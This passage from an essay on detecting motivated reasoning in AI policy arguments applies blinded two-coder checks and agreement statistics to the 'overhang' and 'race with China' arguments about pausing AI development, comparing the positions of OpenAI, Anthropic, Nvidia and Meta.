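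Even a very costly act is evidence mainly of sincerity, and some motivated reasoners make large sacrifices for conclusions they reached badly.

### Step 8: the argument itself

The last step is to list the argument's premises and examine the evidence for and against each one. This is necessary even if the earlier steps turned up nothing suspicious, because disinterested people often make bad arguments too. The earlier steps help by identifying which premises only the organization can verify. If they also found a sacrifice that the organization didn't make, that may point to a consideration its staff left out.

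Assessing the argument first may be fairer, because a checker who has just spent a day on someone's motives may read their argument less generously. But people who have already rejected an argument tend to find its author's motives obvious. A reasonable compromise is for one person to investigate the arguer's interest while another assesses the argument, without sharing notes until both have finished. Someone working alone can write down their confidence in the claim before step 1 and later ask what, apart from the motive, has changed it.

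### Two coders and no names

One careful person can check a single argument, but showing that an organization's arguments generally follow its interests requires a sample of claims and at least two coders who rate them independently.

A third person collects every recommendation in, say, a year of the organization's policy papers, so that nobody can pick out the worst ones. They replace names, products and phrases that could identify the source with neutral wording. Then they write a short profile of the organization's interests, using documents older than the recommendations, and label it "Organization K". They also mix in recommendations from other sources, so the coders can't assume that K made all of them. The coders see each recommendation beside the profile and decide whether K already does what it recommends or would profit from it. At the end the coders guess who made each recommendation,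 and if they are usually right, the blinding has failed.

Names can affect AI coders too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four language models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements. With no source given, average agreement was above 90%. When the same statements were attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement favoring Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Newer models may behave differently, but anyone who uses AI coders should remove nationalities as well as names. It would also be unwise to let a laboratory's own model rate the laboratory.

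Suppose two coders rate 20 claims as follows. **These data are invented.**

| | Coder B: match | Coder B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: match** | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| **Coder A: no match** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The coders agreed on 17 of the 20 claims, or 85%. But two people who nearly always say "match" will often agree by luck. If coder A said "match" 80% of the time and coder B 85% of the time, without reading the claims, both would say "match" on 68% of them (0.80 × 0.85) and "no match" on 3% (0.20 × 0.15). That makes 71% agreement by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, is the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement:

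kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat kappa values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as disagreement, so 0.48 is mediocre. This is partly because kappa can be misleadingly low when more than about 60% of the items fall into one category. If the claims had split about evenly between "match" and "no match", the same 17 agreements would have given a kappa of about 0.70. In a real example from Zec and colleagues, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether they randomized individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly all the trials randomized individuals.

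Zec and colleagues recommend an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. On average the invented coders said "match" 82.5% of the time, so AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.825 × 0.175, or about 0.29:

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29) = 0.79

That looks much better, but the coders agreed on only two cases of "no match". If they had disagreed about one of those two, kappa would have dropped to 0.22. The sample contains too few mismatches to show whether the coders can recognize one, whichever statistic is used. The preparer should add more claims that are likely to go against K's interest, and publish the full table with both statistics.

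The coders then discuss the three disputed claims, as the two teams of economists who coded the quantitative easing studies discussed their own disagreements. Suppose the coders decide that one of the three is a match, which brings the total to 16 out of 20.

A score of 16 out of 20 doesn't by itself show bias, because an unbiased organization could score higher. If its staff honestly worked out the best course of action and then followed it, all 20 of their recommendations would match what they were doing. Hypocrites, who recommend one thing and do another, could score much lower.

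The score means little without a comparison. The coders could rate 20 claims on the same questions by informed outsiders, using the same profile of K. Suppose 14 of those matched, against 16 of K's. A random split of all 40 claims into two groups of 20 would produce a difference of two or more matches about seven times in ten, so this difference is no evidence that K's claims lean toward its interest. If only six of the outsiders' claims matched, chance would be a poor explanation, because a random split would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. K's claims would then lean toward its interest, but selection could still be the reason, and the coders would have to go back to the dates, the changes of interest and the opposite premises. These odds also assume that the claims are independent. If a dozen of them restate one argument, the effective sample is much smaller.

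### How the check goes wrong

The easiest way to get a false result is to describe K's interests too broadly. If the profile includes "influence", nearly every claim will match, because everyone who argues in public wants influence. A coder can say that K supports a new law to burden smaller rivals, or that K opposes the same law to avoid costs. To prevent this, before anyone reads the claims, the preparer should list several recommendations that would go against K's interests. If they can't think of any, the profile is too broad.

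The profile should use only documents older than the claim, because hindsight can distort a coder's judgment of motive. Suppose a laboratory published its model weights in 2023 and its computer rental business boomed in 2025. A coder who knows about the boom will probably assume that rentals were the motive, even if the laboratory's 2023 plans show that it expected to lose money on the release.

Checkers also tend to look harder at people they disagree with. A critic who spends a week in the archives of a company they dislike will almost certainly find that it reversed a position, but the same critic may spend ten minutes on a nonprofit they admire and find nothing. Blinding helps reduce this bias in rating claims, but not in searching for documents. The checker should decide in advance how long to search and which documents to read, and then run the same search on an argument they agree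 with.

The worst mistake is to treat the result of this check as settling whether the claim is true. Central bankers had a clear interest in finding that quantitative easing worked, and their studies were more favorable than other researchers' studies. But half of the academic studies also found a significant effect on output. Across all 54 studies, asset purchases worth 1% of a country's annual output raised that output by an average of 0.24% at the peak. The central banks may have overstated the effect, but a reader who concluded from their interest that there was no effect would probably have been wrong.

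## Checking the overhang argument

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the overhang argument against pausing with a hypothetical case in which governments ban all progress in AI capability for five years, then lift the ban completely. Laboratories could then train models on the better chips that had appeared in the meantime, and capability would rise very quickly to about where it would have been without the ban. Safety researchers would get little time with the models in between, and the public little time to adjust to them.

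The argument is strongest when it includes a claim about when time is most useful. A year with models that are nearly dangerous probably teaches safety researchers more than a year with weak ones. The forum essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* therefore argues for giving up some time now to have more during takeoff. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than humans.)

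Even in this form of the argument, a pause leaves AI no more capable than steady progress would have made it. The harm comes from the same capability arriving more suddenly.

### Chips, methods and uses

A hardware overhang is a supply of chips that laboratories could use for training but don't. An algorithmic overhang is a set of better training methods that nobody has yet tried in a large run. A deployment overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for.

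A halt to large training runs would let chips and methods pile up, but it would shrink the deployment overhang, because businesses would have time to find uses for the models they already had. Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that models had improved so fast that they created overhangs for the laboratories themselves, which slower progress would reduce. If laboratories kept training models but stopped releasing them, the deployment overhang would grow instead.

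### How large the jump would be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year.

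If a one-year halt stopped only large training runs, a laboratory with the same budget could afterward train a model as if it had about 8.9 times as much computing power (1.49 from better chips × 6 from better methods). An older figure of 1.4 for chips gives 8.4. If the halt also stopped research on methods, only the chips would have improved, and the multiple would be about 1.5.

Capability rises much more slowly than computing power, so a ninefold increase in computing power is less alarming than it sounds. Ho and colleagues placed models on a single capability scale, on which the best ones gained about 0.55 points a year. Multiplying computing power by some number adds about 0.168 times that number's natural logarithm to a model's score. An 8.9-fold increase therefore adds 0.37 points, or about eight months of progress at 0.55 points a year.

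The laboratory might also have more money to spend. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved per dollar. If a laboratory kept adding computing power at that rate during the halt, its first run afterwards could have 30 times (5 × 6) as much effective computing power, which would make up for the whole lost year.

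| What continues during a one-year halt | Increase in effective computing power | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.5 times | 1.5 months |
| Better chips and better methods | 8.9 times | 8 months |
| Better methods and the usual growth in computing power | 30 times | 12 months |

In the middle case, the laboratory ends up about four months behind where it would have been without the halt. The world gets that delay and a year to study the existing models, but then eight months of progress arrive in one step.

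These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues call their sixfold estimate "highly uncertain" because it rests on three families of Llama models, which gave annual gains of 1 to 50 times. That range would put the jump in the middle case between 1.5 and 75 times. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, the falling cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for methods as about threefold a year, alongside Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold. A threefold gain would make the jump 4.5 times.

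Google DeepMind paid for the study by Ho and colleagues and employed two of its five authors. A high figure would suit a lab that opposed a halt to training runs, because it would make one look less useful. But anyone using the study to argue against a halt would have to ignore most of the range it reports.

Chips also improve unevenly. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The effect of a halt would therefore depend on when it began. At the average rate, five years of better chips would multiply the computing power a dollar buys by about 7. One year of research on methods produces nearly as large a gain, so it is odd that the debate has been mostly about hardware.

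### What would have to continue during a halt

The arithmetic depends on chip makers continuing as before. AI Impacts doubted that they would, because AI companies are among their main customers and a ban would reduce orders. Chip makers have since become more dependent on those customers. Spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's data.

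But laboratories also need chips to run their models for customers. Thompson thinks that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, use so much computing power that the industry needs everything it is building. If so, a halt only to training might barely reduce chip orders. Laboratories could move some of those chips to training when the halt ended, though this would leave less computing power for customers.

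Research on methods would have to continue too. It relies partly on small experiments, which a halt to large runs would still allow. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. However, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that some methods work only at large scale, and that a laboratory learns to do an enormous run partly by doing a very large one first. It adds that progress brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, which speed up further progress. A halt would weaken these effects, so a full catch-up is unlikely.

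There would also be no sudden jump if the limit stayed in place or rose gradually. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests a ceiling on training that rises in steps. Governments and scientific bodies seldom remove restrictions all at once. When scientists ended the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, they replaced it with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium. But a government might abandon an AI limit more abruptly if a rival country's progress frightened it.

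### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs, cases in which an outside event stopped progress while the technology's main input kept improving, and progress was unusually fast once it resumed. It found one, the land speed record.

Drivers stopped setting land speed records in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft meanwhile, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years without quite returning to the earlier trend. Progress in fiber-optic cables paused and then jumped in a way that looks more like the predicted pattern, but technical problems with the cables themselves caused that pause.

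This is weaker evidence against overhang than several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of the technologies had an outside interruption that later ended, which is needed to test the idea. In the closest match, the jump did happen. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation, which seems about right.

### Who used the argument in 2023

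The overhang argument predates most of the money now at stake. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces it back about a decade to people who were worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think the argument is bad, so they had no reason to give it a respectable origin.

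OpenAI made the overhang argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman, its chief executive, published in February 2023, three months after the company released ChatGPT. OpenAI preferred a gradual transition to AGI and thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Altman wrote that many at the company thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". This view matched OpenAI's interests, since the company was already building more capable models as quickly as it could.

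OpenAI made this argument but still expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It said the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power for new models grew. Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's post to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.

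In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The overhang argument became a common objection to the letter and to pauses in general. At the rates above, a six-month halt to large runs would have led to a fairly small jump in effective computing power, about threefold, or four months of ordinary progress.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written that August, complained that people often failed to say which objection they were making. They might mean that a pause would do more harm than good, or only that it would help less than it seems to because laboratories would catch up afterwards. The catch-up arithmetic directly supports the weaker objection, but the stronger one also needs evidence that the suddenness of the catch-up would do more damage than the delay would prevent.

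Some people with no lab to defend took the argument seriously. Effective altruists held a debate on pausing AI development that year. Everyone in it thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on whether a pause would help or make things worse. OpenAI's interest may explain why it adopted the argument, but not why the argument persuaded so many people elsewhere.

### OpenAI's drive for more chips

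*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, January 2024) reported that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for chip factories because he expected a long shortage. A month later, the Wall Street Journal described a project that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Seeks Trillions To Overhaul Chip Industry*, the investors he approached included the government of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI later announced plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for chips that would draw about 26 gigawatts, roughly the output of 26 nuclear reactors.

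Yudkowsky and Soares thought this showed that the overhang argument had been a "hollow" excuse. That conclusion suits them, since they have long opposed OpenAI's work, but the chip drive still needs an explanation.

Whether it contradicts the argument depends on what the danger is supposed to be. If the danger is that laboratories will suddenly put idle chips to use after a pause, then making more chips does no harm as long as laboratories keep them busy. They seem to be doing so. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, May 2026) describes a compute shortage.

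But Altman's 2023 post was about how fast AI would improve after AGI arrived. The total number of chips affects that speed even if all of them are in use, because a laboratory can switch them from training a model to running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. On those numbers, the chips that trained it could have run 1,250 copies. If the model had been able to do AI research, a laboratory with ten times as many chips could have started with ten times as many automated researchers. The case for reaching AGI soon relied partly on chips still being relatively scarce when AGI arrived, and Altman was trying to increase the supply.

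The best defense is that circumstances had changed. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed chips to serve its customers. If it had held back, other companies would probably have bought the chips instead, leaving the world with the same number. This is a reasonable defense of buying chips but a much weaker defense of a plan to expand the world's supply, since OpenAI's need for chips doesn't show that having more of them would be safe. Chip factories also take years to build, so anyone who expected AGI soon should have expected many of the new chips to arrive around the time when scarcity would be most useful.

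OpenAI acted on the part of the argument that favored training new models soon, which was good for its business, but acted against the part that favored keeping chips scarce, which would have been costly. This suggests the argument had little influence on what the company did. It is weaker evidence about what Altman believed, since the post attributed the view to "many of us" and did not present it as company policy.

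### Slowing down in 2026

By 2026, some of the people best placed to use the overhang argument against slowing down had changed their position or stopped relying on it. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was open to slowing development, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). By the 2023 reasoning, the much larger stock of chips should have made him more worried about a jump in capabilities after a slowdown. But OpenAI had already allowed for slowing down at critical junctures, so this was not a clear reversal.

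Amodei gave a different reason for changing position. He wrote in September that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be very useful. His recommendation changed along with his premise, which counts in his favor. When he rejected a full pause two months later, he did not cite an overhang as a reason.

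Thompson opposes pacing but believes the safety concern behind it is sincere. He also thinks slower progress would help the leading laboratories by giving them time to deal with the overhangs that rapid progress has created. People can therefore use overhangs to argue for or against slowing down, and a laboratory could have a commercial reason to make either argument.

The most useful recent evidence on catching up comes from Lifland (2026), who wants a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, delaying a pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. If the model is even roughly right,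 a laboratory would recover more than nine-tenths of the lost time.

Lifland's group favors pausing all AI research and development, so a low estimate of the time gained by a narrower measure suits its position. But the result also agrees with the simpler arithmetic, in which better methods account for most of the catch-up. If AI is now speeding up research on those methods, as Amodei says, halting only large training runs should gain even less time than it would have in 2023.

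### How good the argument is

The overhang argument works well against a short halt to large training runs that has a fixed end date and doesn't restrict research or chip purchases, because most of the lost progress would probably return quickly. The argument is weak if the halt also covers research on methods. A year of chip improvements alone would add only about six weeks of ordinary progress, although a large stockpile of new chips could add more. A limit that rose gradually would avoid most of the sudden catch-up, even if research continued.

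Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that progress would be gradual even without a pause. They argue that intelligence may have thresholds, as when humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees, too quickly for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might invent methods that let thousands of faster AIs run on the same chips. If they are right, avoiding a pause would not prevent a jump. This is hard to test, but it weakens the claim that steady progress is the safe alternative.

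The value of a pause also depends on what safety researchers would do with the time. A one-year halt to large training runs might give them a year with today's models and a net delay of four months, but eight months of progress would then arrive at once. In 2023 that could easily have been a bad trade, because researchers had little to learn from the models of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, but these are also closer to being dangerous, so a sudden jump from here would be riskier. The overhang argument is a good reason to include research in a pause and to end it gradually, but it doesn't give much support to rejecting every pause.

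## Checking the race argument

The rival in the race argument can be another company or another country. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave a resigned version of the company argument in June 2025. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him saying that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. In the country version, the United States has to build the technology before China does.

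People at AI companies sometimes cite China when asked why their own company is racing. But fear of China doesn't explain why any particular American company should race, because if one leading American laboratory stopped, the others would still be competing with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, arguing that the race to AGI is in practice mostly between American companies.

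### When racing pays

A simple model helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose an actor values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at v and a catastrophe at 0. If the actor races, it has an even chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe is r. If it holds back, the rival wins, but the probability of catastrophe is only 0.1, because a rival that nobody is chasing can take more care. Racing is then the better choice if

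(1 − r)(0.5 + 0.5v) > 0.9v

The left side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race times the average value of the two possible winners. The right side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after holding back times the value of the rival's victory. If v is 0.2, racing is better when 0.6(1 − r) is more than 0.18, which means the risk is below 70%. If v is 0.8, 0.9(1 − r) has to be more than 0.72, so racing is better only when the risk is below 20%.

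| Value of a rival's safe victory (v) | Racing is better up to a catastrophe risk of |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 12% |

Two people who agree that a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe can disagree about whether to join it because one of them thinks worse of the rival. An organization that is already racing has a reason to think badly of its rival. It also has a reason to underestimate the risk of catastrophe, but researchers can at least run experiments on how AI systems misbehave, whereas they have no experiment that shows how a foreign government would use superhuman AI in twenty years.

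Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%. He wasn't speaking specifically about a race, but if we use the upper end of his range as r, racing is better only if v is below about 0.71. Someone who expects the Chinese Communist Party to entrench a dictatorship could easily put v that low. Such a low v is much harder to defend when the rival is Google. The race argument is therefore weaker between companies than between countries, unless the other company is so careless that it is likely to cause a catastrophe even without a race.

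That exception matters because if holding back left a risk of 30% rather than 10%, the tolerable risk of racing at v = 0.8 would rise from 20% to about 38%. An arguer who says "they'll be reckless whatever we do" is making a claim about the risk left by holding back, which is another number that a racing organization would like to be high.

The model also leaves out agreements. If both sides took care, each would have an even chance of winning, at a risk of only 10%. For an actor with a pessimistic v of 0.2, that would be worth 0.54, compared with 0.42 for racing at a 30% risk and 0.18 for holding back alone. Even if a failed attempt at an agreement let the rival win, trying would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above two in three. An actor that thinks badly of its rival should therefore be very interested in how to verify an agreement, whether with another government or with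 another laboratory (where trust is a problem of its own). Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if people really thought both a race and a Chinese victory would be horrible, they would at least bring up the idea of a treaty.

### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began to use these fears. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people at OpenAI did not give China as a reason when the organization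 began in 2015. If both accounts are right, OpenAI adopted this reason within about two years of its founding, when it could help raise money.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defense contractors used the same argument to call for military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and two of the companies that had warned about China, Palantir and Scale AI, won large contracts.

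Some people who spread the idea had nothing to sell, so a wish for sales doesn't explain their view, though they may still have been wrong. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and including many industry figures, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips in October 2022. Some of the officials behind those controls had worked at CSET or studied existential risk at Oxford, and they worried that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, another research center that influenced the policy.

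Transformer's main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. The article discloses this and still counts the foundation among those who shaped the policy, which makes that part of its account more credible.

By 2025 the race argument had support from both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator saying at the same hearing that America must beat China. It also quotes Altman asking them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

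It is harder to tell who persuaded whom. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and describes several senators taking up a theme after industry witnesses had raised it, linking lightly regulated AI to American values and competition with hostile countries. But witnesses prepare for the senators they will face, and many senators were worried about China long before anyone from an AI company testified. Companies may have used the argument so much because their audience already believed it. Sacks's remark fits this reading too.

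The US government has defended light regulation of AI from opposite premises. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a surprisingly good model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said this showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for regulation, saying that America was ahead, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). A comfortable lead should make at least some safety rules easier to accept, though one could reply that a country should hurry whether its lead is large or small.

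### What four companies concluded from the same premise

Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all argued that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. If that premise determined their policies, the policies should be similar.

**Nvidia** concludes that America should sell chips to China. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in a statement to Congress in December 2026 that a total ban would push China to build up its own chip industry and that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted some limits for national security. The year before, he complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".

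Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal that raised suspicions of Chinese influence, which investigators have not confirmed. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. While he was gone, the company announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips to China, including the H200, although the government had approved the sales. The halt could have cost Nvidia a lot of money, but nothing had weakened the argument for exports. Political pressure on the company had grown, so the halt mostly shows that Nvidia also has an interest in staying on good terms with Washington.

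The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) observes that before the scandal, ordinary self-interest had been an easy explanation for Huang's position. Mueller, who directs a research group on internet governance, complains in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the talk of spies kept people from asking whether export controls work. He thinks they don't, because they push Chinese companies toward local suppliers. He also says that Beijing has been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If so, Nvidia gave up less by halting shipments than the approvals suggest, and Huang's fear that bans will create a Chinese chip industry may be out of date, since Beijing is building one anyway.

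**Anthropic** draws the opposite conclusion about chips. Its May 2026 policy paper said that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls had helped preserve their large lead in computing power. In July, a statement under Amodei's name asked policymakers to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two measures would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributes these measures to commercial motives, though Chinese state media have an obvious interest in doing so.

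Some of Anthropic's positions serve its commercial interests less well. The proposed tests would apply to its own models too. Amodei opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because he thought it wouldn't stop bad actors. He conceded that a ban would protect companies like his from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. His opposition to the ban is better evidence of his motives than his statement about them, although critics had been accusing the company of wanting a ban, so supporting one would have been embarrassing.

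Anthropic's warnings may also have cost it money. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration put export controls on the company's newest models in June 2026 and restored global access to one of them about two weeks later. Critics said the company had talked the government into the controls. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Anthropic didn't choose this cost, so it is little evidence of the company's sincerity before June. Amodei published another long warning in September, when he knew what warnings could lead to, and that is stronger evidence.

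**OpenAI** uses the premise mainly to ask for help with growth. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and in connection with every proposal. It asked the government to speed up data-center construction, use more AI and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Each request matches OpenAI's interests, since it needs computing power, customers and data. Its president, Greg Brockman, also helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Altman later told staff he was open to slowing down, which fits poorly with these requests, but the requests were formal policy and his remark was not.

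**Meta** uses the race premise to argue against regulation. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Yet in 2016 he went jogging in Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. China's technology companies had grown in the meantime, which might have changed his view, but he gave the warning when senators were considering whether to regulate his company.

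The companies also split over open-weight models. In July 2026 a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposing early restrictions on such models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories. Nvidia and Meta supported the letter, but Anthropic did not sign it, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026). Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, and Meta has released many open models, while Anthropic charges for access to closed ones.

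| Company | What it wants in order to keep America ahead | How this suits its business | What suits it less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China, open-weight models | More customers for chips | Halted some approved sales |
| Anthropic | Strict chip controls, less distillation, mandatory testing | Weaker competitors | Opposed a ban on Chinese models; testing would cover its own |
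| OpenAI | Data centers, government contracts, looser copyright, light regulation | Computing power, customers, data | Altman's openness to slowing down |
| Meta | Fewer state laws, open-weight models | Lower costs, freedom to release models | Little in these requests |

Nvidia and Anthropic can't both be right that their chip policy is the one that keeps America ahead. There are reasonable grounds for disagreement. Denying China chips now matters a great deal if AI will become decisive within a few years, but exports look better if the contest is about whose technology the world uses over decades. The answer also depends on how fast Huawei could replace Nvidia's chips. People with no chips or models to sell disagree too. Secretary of State Marco Rubio supports controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, while Mueller opposes the whole approach. Someone can reach either view without reasoning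 badly, but it would be quite a coincidence if each company just happened to be convinced by the evidence for the view that is more profitable for it.

Selection may explain some of this coincidence, since Amodei already favored restricting rivals' access to chips in a 2024 essay. Four companies are also a small sample, and nearly any China policy helps somebody in the industry. Still, the comparison is good evidence that "we must beat China" by itself leaves most policy questions open. A reader should ask what else a company had to assume to get from that claim to its request.

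### The case against racing

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has been making this case since at least 2022, when she argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine would be dangerous should consider not building it. Her 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, points out that the winner might be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might sprint and would be less careful.

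Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies are certainly racing, but that this doesn't mean racing is in their interest. People often confuse the two claims. If several cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, it doesn't follow that your city should get the biggest one. The distinction matters because companies cite the supposed incentive to race both to excuse the risks they impose on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

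*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the incentives more formally. It starts with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might give, where higher numbers are better for the actor.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Actor races** | 4, later lowered to 3 | 2, later lowered to 1 |

With the original numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for the actor whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

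Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both race. A race makes catastrophes more likely, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive or nuclear war, and learning how to make AI do what its developers intend would not prevent all of them. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it.

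In the revised game, the payoff for racing alone is 3 instead of 4 because the winner might not get to dominate anyone. A small lead may not be enough, and a government that is behind could steal the leader's models, distill them or sabotage a data center. An actor then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

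This result is fragile, because if racing alone were worth 3.5, racing would again be better whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings and call their doubts about dominance inconclusive, so winning alone may be better than a world where nobody races. But they may also have overrated racing. They note that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, an actor might do better to hold back even while its rival raced, which is equivalent to v being high.

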